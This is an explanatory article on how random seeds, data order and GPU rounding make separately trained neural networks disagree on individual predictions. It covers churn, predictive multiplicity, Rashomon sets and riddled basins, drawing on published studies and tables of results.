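# Hidden randomness in neural network training and the unreported brittleness of predictions

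## What does a single test score leave out about a trained classifier?

Training a neural network involves random choices, and the finished network depends on them. If a developer repeats the training with the same data, code and settings but different random choices, the second network will usually reach almost the same accuracy but will still answer some cases differently. Developers usually publish or deploy only one network, and users can't tell from its accuracy or its answers what the other network would have answered.

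Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, illustrate this with five networks they trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes that is a standard benchmark for image classifiers. All five have the same design and learned from the same photographs, and each classifies about 76% of the test photographs correctly. Yet the networks can assign different classes to the same photograph. Even when they agree on the right class, they can give it very different probabilities.

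### How a network arrives at a class

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes the classifier from the learning algorithm, which constructs a classifier from labelled examples. A test score measures one classifier, but chance enters through the learning algorithm that produced it. A neural network computes its answer by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The ImageNet networks above have roughly 25 million weights each, and training is the process of finding good values for them.

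The training program starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, often between 32 and 256, runs them through the network and computes a loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and 2.3 if p is 0.1. The gradient g gives, for every weight, the direction in which the batch's average loss rises and how steeply it rises. The program then takes a small step the other way, w ← w − ηg, where η is the step size, and goes on to the next batch. It stops after many passes through the data.

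Computers make the random choices in training with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples, and a few other choices. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure, from seed to finished weights. The seed's value is arbitrary, so before training there is no reason to prefer 7 to 8.

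Developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set to see how the network does on cases that played no part in training. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the predicted class matches the label. The network outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and accuracy ignores the rest of the list. Suppose one run gives a photograph 0.45 for "wolf", 0.40 for "husky" and 0.15 for everything else, and the next run swaps the first two. Each of those two probabilities has changed by only 0.05, but the predicted class is different. Near-ties like this do not explain all the disagreement, because the networks still differed substantially when Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the whole lists of probabilities.

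### The missing spread and the missing firmness

Dietterich gives the example of a company that wants to sell an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company trains a classifier, builds it into the instrument and states its accuracy. A score from one run is the right number for that purpose, because every instrument contains the same network and the score estimates how often that network will be right on similar cells. But a researcher who wants to know whether the training method is any good needs to know how much the score would change if the company trained again. And a patient needs to know whether the prediction for one particular cell is brittle, meaning that it would probably change if the company trained again.

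The spread of scores does not reliably indicate how brittle the predictions are. Suppose two networks, A and B, sort 1,000 test cases into two classes, and each makes 100 errors, on different cases. Both score 90%, but their predictions differ on 200 cases. If B instead makes the same 100 errors as A and 30 more, the scores are 90% and 87%, a gap large enough to decide many comparisons between methods, even though the networks agree on 970 cases.

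If the test scores of two networks differ by three percentage points, at least 3% of their predictions must differ, so a wide spread in scores implies some brittle predictions. Networks with equal scores can still disagree on many cases. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the share of cases on which two networks disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so two networks with 76% accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 48% of cases. Over ten ImageNet runs, they found a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.11 percentage points, but two networks disagreed on 15.22% of images on average. When one network classified an image correctly, a network from another run gave it a different class 5.87% of the time, compared with 44.77% when the first network was wrong.

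The same thing happens in medicine. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained CheXNet, a network that detects 14 findings in chest x-rays, with 50 seeds. Each run started from the same pre-trained weights, so the seed affected only the order of the training batches. For the same radiograph, the highest probability across the runs was typically about 11 or 12 times the lowest (the mean logarithm of the ratio was 2.45). This ratio somewhat exaggerates the variability, because it grows with the number of runs and because a change from 0.001 to 0.012 would rarely change a doctor's mind. But the standard deviation for a radiograph was, on average, 54% of its mean probability, and the usual summary score on a large test set did not fully reflect this variability.

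Reporting the mean and standard deviation of a classifier's score over ten training runs shows how much the score varies, but not how stable each prediction is. A laboratory could instead publish one score and state, for each prediction, how many of ten networks agree with it. Researchers often do neither. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, says that reporting a single run is common in computer vision, and attributes this to the rise of large models and large training sets.

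### Seed, training data and test set

A score could also have come out differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the seed. Dietterich lists the internal randomness of the learning algorithm beside the random selection of the training data and the random selection of the test data. (He adds mislabelled test cases, which put a floor under every classifier's error rate.)

Once a network has been trained, its measured accuracy depends on chance only through the sample of test cases. If the network errs with probability τ on each of n independent cases, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(τ(1−τ)/n). CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 94% has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The accuracies of the ten CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, all tested on the same images, had a standard deviation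 of 0.11 points. More test images would reduce the sampling error but would not make any prediction less brittle.

Predictions would vary with the training data even if training involved no randomness. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study labels that record events that could have turned out differently. For example, a borrower who repaid a loan could have defaulted with the same income and history. A dataset records only one outcome of each event. To illustrate the effect, they keep the data points fixed, draw the labels three times from the same underlying probabilities, and fit a straight-line boundary each time. Four points change sides between fits. A developer can measure variation from the seed by training again, but a lender cannot repeat the same loan to get another label. George and colleagues therefore estimate the effect using substitute labels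 generated by the fitted model, and they acknowledge that this estimate is biased in general.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources on five tasks, from image classification to peptide binding, by varying one source at a time over 200 runs. Resampling the data changed the measured performance most. The starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the order of the examples produced about as much as the starting weights. But resampling changes both the training set and the remaining cases used for testing, and on the three classification tasks the binomial formula above reproduced the resulting spread fairly well. Much of the variance from resampling therefore probably comes from which cases happen to be in the test set, and is weak evidence of how much the trained networks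 differ.

The ranking does not hold everywhere. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model with the same corpus, settings and benchmark, changing only the seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which people usually quote as the error bar. The researchers write that they had previously compared training recipes on the untested assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score.

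### Another run and another input

Brittleness here means that a prediction for the same input changes with the training seed. Engineers often worry about a different weakness, in which the weights stay fixed but sensor noise or a few altered pixels change the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, call a network locally robust at an input x if it gives the class of x to every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. One run's network may give the same class to an x-ray and all its slightly altered versions, while the next run's network gives all of them another class. Both networks are then robust at that x-ray, but the prediction is still brittle because it depends on the seed.

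The seed can also affect robustness. Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds to read handwritten digits, then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove local robustness mathematically, on 100 test images per network. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. This contrast is slightly exaggerated because Le and Cao stopped every run once it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, and a missing proof does not show that the network is sensitive there. Still, a spread of that size is hard to attribute to time limits alone. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that they surveyed gave a confidence interval, and the largest improvement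 any of them claimed was 9.85 points.

### From the Rashomon effect to predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew of the problem before the rise of deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is a regression that may use only five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such equations, and many of them may fit within 1% of the best one while implying that different variables are important. With decision trees, he could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also ran a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.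 Breiman was troubled by the question of which of the 32 pictures of the data to believe, but he did not consider what happens to a person for whom two of the solutions give different predictions.

Several groups later took up that question. In 2016 Cormier and colleagues used the term churn for the share of cases on which two models predict different classes. They wanted new versions of a model to change few of the old version's predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues applied the term to repeated training runs on the same data. In 2019 Fisher and colleagues formalized the effect with the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. A year later Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions on individual cases from models of nearly equal accuracy.

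Also in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score do not determine how the chosen model behaves in use. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, object that D'Amour's group measured only how much total accuracy varied between models and ignored which errors each model made. Underspecification and multiplicity overlap but are not synonyms. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), for instance, treats underspecification, noise in the data and randomness in training as causes of multiplicity that remain after a developer has settled on the problem, the data and the type of model.

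By 2025 predictive multiplicity was the most familiar form of the effect, and 35% of the papers in the systematic review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) dealt with it. Counting near-equal models is not enough to measure it. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained 100 networks for each setting, varying either the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training). Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within a given tolerance of the best, but their predictions conflicted more.

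## Where does the randomness in training come from, and can it be switched off?

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. For example, the starting weights are random because they have to differ between neurons, the units that each combine their inputs into one number. If two neurons in the same layer began with identical weights, gradient descent would change both in the same way at every step, and they would remain copies of each other.

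The order of the examples matters because each step of gradient descent begins where the last one ended. Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 0, and each step moves it halfway to the best value for the current batch. That value is 1 for batch A and 3 for batch B. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If B comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the program often reshuffles the examples before every pass through the data.

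Two other sources of randomness, data augmentation and dropout, are optional. Data augmentation randomly alters the training examples, for instance by cropping a photograph or flipping it left to right, so that the network trains on more varied examples than the dataset contains. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, point out that randomness from these optional sources tends to improve accuracy, so developers have a reason to keep it.

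All these choices come from the pseudo-random number generator, so fixing its seed fixes them too. But the seed does not control how the hardware rounds numbers.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Training programs commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds every result to fit. This means the order of addition can change the total of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer adds the last two first, the exact result is −99,999,999, which has too many digits. The computer rounds it to −100,000,000, so the total is 0.

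In training, adding numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits of a sum. But training involves many such sums, because the gradient of a batch is an average over many examples. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among thousands of parallel threads and adds their results in the order they finish, which can vary from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested one operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network routines for GPUs, and found that its output varied by 0.003%. Developers cannot control this variation with a random seed, but they can turn it off by switching to routines that always give the same result and usually take longer.

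### Removing one source at a time

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured what each source contributes. They trained a small image network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 five times per setting and held some of the sources constant. With nothing held constant, the churn between two runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) was 7.96%. The other settings gave these results:

| Held constant across the five runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
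| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Batch order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

With the same starting weights and the same images in the same order, repeated runs on the CPU still had identical weights after 10,000 steps. On the GPU, the weights diverged within 100 steps under the same conditions. The finished GPU networks disagreed on about 370 of the 10,000 test images, and rounding was the only possible cause.

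The CPU results also show that the effects of the sources do not simply add up. Fixing the starting weights lowered churn by 2.2 points, and fixing the batch order lowered it by 0.1. Fixing both removed all 8 points of churn, rather than the roughly 2.3 expected if the effects were additive. Either source can therefore produce most of the churn without the other, so fixing only one helps little.

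### Small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen found even smaller differences between the effects of each source. For each source of randomness, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. Two networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of the data varied, and 10.7% when only the augmentation varied. They still disagreed on 10.5% when the only variation came from rounding in cuDNN. Varying everything at once gave 10.7%. In a small language model, the figure was 17.3% when either the starting weights or random operations such as dropout varied alone, and 17.4% when both did.

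To explain this, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They trained a network deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74%. After three passes, they were 30.85% and 41.27%. Both networks ended at about 90%, but their final losses differed by roughly 18 million times the size of the original change. When they repeated the experiment with a different randomly chosen weight in each run, the results varied about as much as with any other source of randomness.

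Gradient descent can amplify a tiny difference between two training runs. Suppose both runs process the same batch, but one weight differs between them by a tiny amount δ. After the step w ← w − ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient, the difference is approximately (1 − ηh)δ. Here h is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. The difference shrinks if h is positive and ηh is below 2. It grows if h is negative, or if the step size is large enough that ηh exceeds 2. A network with only one layer has a bowl-shaped loss with no negative curvature, and Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change had hardly any effect on how such a network trained. Deeper networks have regions of negative curvature, where differences can grow with each step.

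Growth of this kind makes the size of the original difference almost irrelevant. If a difference doubles every ten steps, it grows from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 in about 240 steps. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 passes, or about 49,000 steps. A rounding error starts out much smaller than the difference between two sets of starting weights, but training is long enough for its effect to become about as large. The growth eventually stops because both runs are learning from the same data, and the two networks end up about as far apart as any two trained by that procedure.

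This may also explain why the two groups got different results. In the experiment of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, rounding alone produced only about half of the usual churn. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the single-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. A short run may end before a tiny difference has grown to full size. The step size probably matters too. Jordan cites an earlier finding by Fort and colleagues that, with a step size below the optimum, the order of the data affects churn less than the starting weights do. This would make sense if small steps amplify differences less, because two random sets of starting weights are already far apart when training begins.

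Researchers disagree about when training is most sensitive to perturbations. In *The Butterfly Effect*, a paper from the research institute Mila, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe an early "chaotic" phase in which even extremely small perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect of a perturbation diminishes rapidly as training goes on. The distance between two networks' weights can be a misleading measure of divergence, because networks can contain the same neurons in a different order and compute the same function. The researchers therefore also matched up the neurons and checked whether a barrier of higher loss still separated the networks, and they compared the networks' internal activity.

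Summers and Dinneen tested the idea that the early phase of training is decisive and rejected it. They trained 100 networks identically for a number of passes through the data before letting one source of randomness vary. Even after 50 identical passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as if that source had varied from the start. Introducing it later reduced the spread only gradually.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Summers and Dinneen let the source keep varying until the end of training, so it introduced new differences at every step, and 50 passes were only a tenth of their training. Altıntaş and colleagues studied small disturbances to runs that were otherwise the same. One rounding error late in training may well have little effect even if thousands of reshuffled batches have a large one. Summers and Dinneen also measured only the spread of accuracy in this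 experiment, which is a poor guide to how many predictions change. Controlling only the first few passes is not enough for a developer who wants to remove the variation.

### Riddled basins

The single-bit experiment shows that tiny differences can grow, but not whether an even smaller difference would be harmless. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that in many cases no difference is small enough to be harmless. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Alto Adige's *A rendere imprevedibili le IA è una questione di matematica*.

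The argument uses dynamical systems theory, in which training is a rule that moves a point (the list of all weights) step by step. An attractor is a set of points where the movement ends up, and its basin of attraction contains all the starting points that lead there. Basins often resemble the catchment areas of two rivers. Near the watershed, a small shift can send a raindrop to the other river, but anywhere else a small enough shift makes no difference. In a riddled basin, even the smallest shift from any starting point can lead to a different attractor.

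Ly and Gong use the uncertainty exponent, φ, to measure how the probability of different outcomes depends on the difference between starting weights. Let f(ε) be the probability that two runs end in different attractors if their starting weights differ by at most about ε. For small ε, f(ε) is proportional to ε^φ. If φ = 1, halving ε halves the probability. If φ is close to zero, bringing the starting weights closer together hardly reduces the probability, because halving it requires dividing ε by 2^(1/φ).

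They first study a network with two hidden neurons and four weights, trained on eight random data points. Every step uses all eight points, so nothing in the training is random. According to the theory, three conditions together are sufficient for riddling:

- Some region of the weight space is invariant, which means that training never leaves it once inside, and it contains a chaotic attractor.
- Within that attractor are exceptional points from which a small push out of the region grows.
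- At least one other attractor exists elsewhere.

The invariant region here comes from the symmetry that makes random starting weights necessary. If the two neurons have identical weights, their weights stay identical throughout training, so all networks with two identical neurons form an invariant plane. At a large step size (η = 2.5), Ly and Gong found that nearby paths within the plane separate, which is characteristic of chaos. Training also pulls weights from outside towards the plane on average, but they moved away from it over 25.3% of 32-step stretches and 0.8% of 512-step stretches. Ly and Gong take these reversals as evidence for the exceptional points, which they could not locate directly. Weights that escape can end up in a different plane, where the second neuron is the negative of the first, or grow without limit.

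The measured exponent was 0.0126, so halving the probability of different outcomes would require making the starting difference almost 24 orders of magnitude smaller. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, which would reduce the probability by only about a fifth.

### How far the evidence reaches

A four-weight network is far smaller than an x-ray classifier, and checking the conditions directly in a large network is not feasible. For deep networks, Ly and Gong rely on earlier observations that symmetry, chaos and attraction to invariant regions are common, and on experiments in which they looked for the same signs. Their main experiment uses VGG-12, a 12-layer image network that they reduced to 12,036 weights, compared with about 25 million in the ImageNet networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. They trained it to recognize handwritten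 digits on data with half the labels deliberately wrong, and it still reached a test accuracy of about 98%.

In this network, training drives the weights of some neurons to zero, and Ly and Gong identify a run's outcome by which neurons those are. They counted 1,772 outcomes on one map of starting points. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002, both on a GPU and on a CPU with every source of randomness removed. When they flipped the lowest bit of a single weight, 47.7% of pairs of runs had different outcomes.

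Despite that figure, far fewer than half of the predictions changed. Churn between networks with almost identical starting weights levelled off at about 2.9%, so many of the different outcomes are networks that classify nearly all the digits in the same way. The 2.9% is the relevant number for someone who depends on a prediction. It also did not fall as the starting weights came closer together, which is the stronger evidence for the theory. With correct labels, churn was 3.5% but dropped to zero once the starting differences became small enough, a drop that Ly and Gong attribute to floating-point errors.

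They also fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Churn averaged 27% and did not fall when they made the starting differences ten billion times smaller. Churn cannot exceed the sum of two networks' error rates, so these networks must have misclassified at least 13.5% of the reviews on average. Some of the churn may therefore reflect poor fine-tuning.

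When Ly and Gong reduced the step size for BERT from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, churn fell to 0.1%. For the digit network with correct labels, a hundredfold reduction lowered it to about 0.4%. In most of the configurations they tested, though not all, reducing churn this way made training worse. ABC Color's *Llevar a la IA al borde del caos puede ayudarla a aprender* (2026) describes a similar result from IFISC, a Spanish research institute. Training ran smoothly with small steps and broke down with very large ones. It was fastest in between, where nearly identical networks could already diverge drastically.

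Ly and Gong call riddling a "candidate" organising principle. The case for it is strong in the four-weight network. In the larger ones, churn that does not shrink with the starting difference is consistent with riddling but does not prove it, because churn measures differences between predictions, not the shape of a basin. The "limit" in their title applies to approximate repetition. Riddling would rule out getting the same network from starting weights, or from arithmetic, that are only approximately the same, but their CPU runs give the same network every time when the starting weights are identical to the last bit and the computation is deterministic.

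### What deterministic training costs

A GPU can repeat a training run exactly, but only with routines that always add numbers in the same order. Summers and Dinneen found that using these routines in cuDNN reduced speed by about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues compared several networks and types of GPU and found that the slowdown varied dramatically. In the worst case, deterministic training added 746% to the training time, so a ten-hour job would take about 85 hours. The TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks, is deterministic by design. Newer software is also meant to make results match across machines. For example, Microsoft's *RepDL* (2025) is meant to make both training and later use repeatable to the last bit.

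Whether the rounding noise is worth removing depends partly on how much harm it does. Zhuang and colleagues mention that Pham and colleagues had examined the role of software in 2020, but only on a single machine. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on several GPU types with only the seeded choices varying, with only the hardware and software noise varying, and with both varying. Average accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, it was 76.60% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points when only the hardware and software noise varied, and 76.58% with a standard deviation of 0.10 points when both varied. The hardware and software noise caused less churn than the seeded choices, but still a substantial amount.

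Accuracy within a single class varied much more between runs than overall accuracy did. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a network to detect one attribute in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The results varied disproportionately for men and for old people, the groups with the fewest examples of the attribute. It appeared in 1,387 photographs of men, compared with 22,880 of women.

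Accuracy varies more between runs within a single class than it does overall, partly because each class has fewer test images. A class in CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images, a tenth of the test set, so if predictions changed independently between runs, accuracy within a class would vary about three times as much as overall accuracy. The larger spread therefore does not prove that training is less stable for rare groups, but a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can still miss large changes in the network's accuracy on a small group.

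In the ablation on CIFAR-10, fixing all the seeded choices on a GPU more than halved the usual churn. Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that developers should control randomness at every level or not bother at all therefore seems too strong. But they are right that partial control gives no guarantee, and in Summers and Dinneen's long training runs it would have barely reduced churn.

### What a fixed seed leaves open

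A developer who fixes the seed and accepts the overhead of deterministic routines can rebuild the same network. This helps track down programming errors and lets an auditor check that a network came from the stated data and code.

Fixing the seed does not make the predictions any less brittle. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 seeds produce a network that approves a certain loan application, and the other 40 produce one that rejects it. If the developer trains 100 times with seed 7, all 100 networks may approve it. That is one draw repeated 100 times, and the developer can find the rejections only by training with other seeds. Nothing about the applicant makes seed 7 a better choice than a seed that leads to rejection.

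*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019) argues that deterministic code lets other researchers reproduce a number exactly, but the conclusion drawn from it may still fail if they change something that should not matter, such as the seed. The paper supports making methods repeatable, but warns that this cannot replace accounting for variation in results.

A fixed seed also does not keep predictions stable for long. Companies retrain their networks as new data arrives, update their software and replace their hardware. Changing one bit in one weight can be enough to alter the course of training, so any of these changes can have much the same effect as a new seed. The network may approve an application in March and reject the same application in April, even though the few new records in the training data have no bearing on it.

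## How often do equally accurate networks disagree about the same case?

A developer who wants to know how many predictions another seed would change has to train a second network and compare the two case by case. The simplest summary of that comparison is churn:

churn(f, g) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

Here f and g are the two networks, the sum runs over the test cases x₁ to xₙ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the correct labels, so a developer can also compute churn on unlabelled cases.

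### How error rates limit churn

When two networks f and g disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, because two correct predictions would be the same. Churn therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is the limit mentioned earlier, churn(f, g) ≤ e(f) + e(g), where e is a network's error rate. The sum can be larger than the churn because it counts twice any case that both networks get wrong.

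With two classes, the number of disagreements at a given accuracy depends only on how many errors the classifiers share. In the earlier example, two classifiers each make 100 errors on 1,000 cases. If they share b errors, each makes 100 − b errors that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 200 − 2b cases, which can be anything from 0 to 200. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 and disagree on about 180 cases.

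With more than two classes, two networks can also disagree about a case that both get wrong, for example when one calls a fox a wolf and the other calls it a husky. Churn is then e(f) + e(g) − b − s, where b is now the share of cases that both get wrong and s is the share that both assign to the same wrong class.

### Churn on image benchmarks

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn over ten ordinary training runs per dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives the highest possible churn as twice the average error rate.

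| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 93.97% | 73.26% | 76.00% |
| Highest possible churn | 12.1% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Measured churn | 5.72% | 26.77% | 15.22% |
| Churn where the first network is right | 2.62% | 11.42% | 5.87% |
| Churn where the first network is wrong | 53.82% | 68.77% | 44.77% |

Churn is only a third to a half of its maximum, so different runs make many of the same errors. Accuracy still predicts churn poorly. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks are less than three percentage points apart in accuracy, but the CIFAR-100 networks disagree on almost twice the share of images.

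The last two rows also let us work out how the networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, the first network is right and the second wrong on about 2.5% of images, and the reverse happens equally often. These cases make up most of the churn. On ImageNet, they account for about 9 of the 15 percentage points of churn, and in the other 6 both networks are wrong but predict different classes. Two ImageNet networks also give the same wrong class to about 13% of the photographs. Churn does not include these errors, and comparing the two networks would not reveal them.

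To test whether near-ties explain the churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues defined a surrogate churn. They divide each network's probabilities by the largest one, then take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two scaled lists. In the earlier near-tie, where two runs swap probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 between "wolf" and "husky", the surrogate is 0.11. If they swap 0.95 and 0.03 instead, it is 0.97.

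The surrogate averaged 6.41% on CIFAR-10, 37.19% on CIFAR-100 and 35.01% on ImageNet, which was higher than the churn on all three datasets. If the networks differed only in near-ties, it would be far below the churn, so this shows that the runs produce substantially different probabilities. It is weaker evidence about how many of the changed predictions were firm, because the surrogate also counts changes that leave the top class the same, and with 1,000 classes many small changes add up.

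In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) also object that churn only takes final decisions into account. For two-class classifiers, they calculate the gap between the network's two raw scores on every test case and compare the distribution of these gaps with the average distribution over many runs. This can reveal differences that churn misses, but the distribution does not show which case has which gap. If a second run swaps the scores of two patients, the distribution stays the same even though both diagnoses may have changed.

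### Measures for more than two networks

Churn between two networks may be unusually high or low, and it does not show how often a third network would disagree with both. Researchers therefore use several measures for larger groups of networks. In the table below, L is a model's loss or error rate, L* is the lowest value any model achieves, and t is a tolerance the researcher chooses.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
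| --- | --- | --- |
| Rashomon set R | all f with L(f) ≤ L* + t | Which models are nearly as good as the best one? |
| Ambiguity | (1/n) Σ 1[some f and g in R have f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)] | For what share of cases does the choice among these models matter? |
| Discrepancy | the largest churn(f₀, g) for any g in R | How many predictions can change if one other model replaces f₀? |
| Per-case disagreement d(x) | P[f(x) ≠ g(x)] for two random training runs | How likely are two runs to disagree about this case? |
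| Self-consistency | 1 − d(x) | How likely are they to agree about it? |

Nobody can list every neural network in a Rashomon set, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those whose performance is within the tolerance of the best one's. They call the networks they keep the empirical Rashomon set.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced ambiguity and discrepancy in 2020. The model f₀ is the one the developer would otherwise deploy. A case counts toward ambiguity if any model in the set gives a different answer from f₀, and different models may be responsible for different cases. For discrepancy, the differing answers must all come from a single replacement model, so it cannot be larger than ambiguity.

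Ambiguity can be much larger than churn or discrepancy. Suppose that ten classifiers each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 cases with two classes. All ten get the same 50 cases wrong, and each also gets 50 wrong that the other nine get right. Any two classifiers disagree on 100 cases, so churn and discrepancy are both 10%. But there are 500 cases on which one classifier disagrees with the other nine, so ambiguity is 50%.

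On each of those 500 cases, one classifier disagrees with the other nine. Nine of the 45 possible pairs therefore disagree, so d(x) is 0.2 and self-consistency is 0.8. Averaging d(x) over all 1,000 cases gives 0.1, the same as the average churn. The two averages always match because both are calculated from the same disagreements, one by averaging over cases and the other by averaging over pairs.

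If there are two classes and a share p of all possible runs predicts the first, then d(x) = 2p(1 − p). Self-consistency is 1 if all runs agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. It is 0.52 for a loan application that is approved with 60% of seeds. Only the last two measures in the table describe a single case, so only they are directly relevant to whether an individual prediction is brittle.

### Why ambiguity grows with the number of networks

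A case is ambiguous if even one network disagrees with the others, and adding more networks cannot remove that disagreement. Ambiguity can therefore only rise or stay the same as a set grows. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) call this monotonicity in *Data as a Lever*. Widening the tolerance has the same effect because it lets more networks into the set.

In the example above, an eleventh classifier of the same kind would raise ambiguity to 55%, and a nineteenth would raise it to 95%. Churn between any two of them would still be 10%, and each ambiguous case would have a self-consistency of about 0.9. An applicant who heard that 95% of decisions were ambiguous might think nearly every decision was a toss-up, although 18 of the 19 classifiers would agree on each ambiguous case.

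Ambiguity is suitable for measuring whether any equally good model would have decided differently. It overstates the risk that a single retrained network will do so, and an ambiguity figure means little without the number of networks compared and the accuracy tolerance used to select them.

### One hundred networks per setting

In a September 2026 preprint, Apicella and colleagues measured both the size of the Rashomon set and its ambiguity. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). A small network with two hidden layers classified the tabular data, and a 20-layer image network classified the images.

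For each dataset and each of four batch sizes, they trained one pool of 100 networks per source of randomness and a fourth pool in which they varied all three sources, or 8,000 networks in all. The networks' accuracies had these standard deviations, in percentage points, at a batch size of 32:

| Source varied | Letters | Digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
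| Starting weights | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Order of the data | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

As described earlier, varying the starting weights gives smaller Rashomon sets but more conflicting predictions, and this pattern was clearest on the tabular data. It is consistent with the rule that adding models to a set cannot reduce ambiguity, because that rule applies only when one set contains the other, and these sets come from separate pools.

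The size of an empirical Rashomon set depends mostly on how much the networks' accuracies vary. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For the spoken letters, a tolerance of three points would then include about a quarter of the networks with different starting weights and about four-fifths of those with different dropout. This calculation doesn't depend on which cases the networks get wrong, so there is little reason to expect the size of the set to track disagreement.

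On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%. That figure reflects disagreement across all 100 networks and is far above the churn between any typical pair. The networks were about 86% accurate, so two typical ones could disagree on at most about 28% of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about 93%, ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%.

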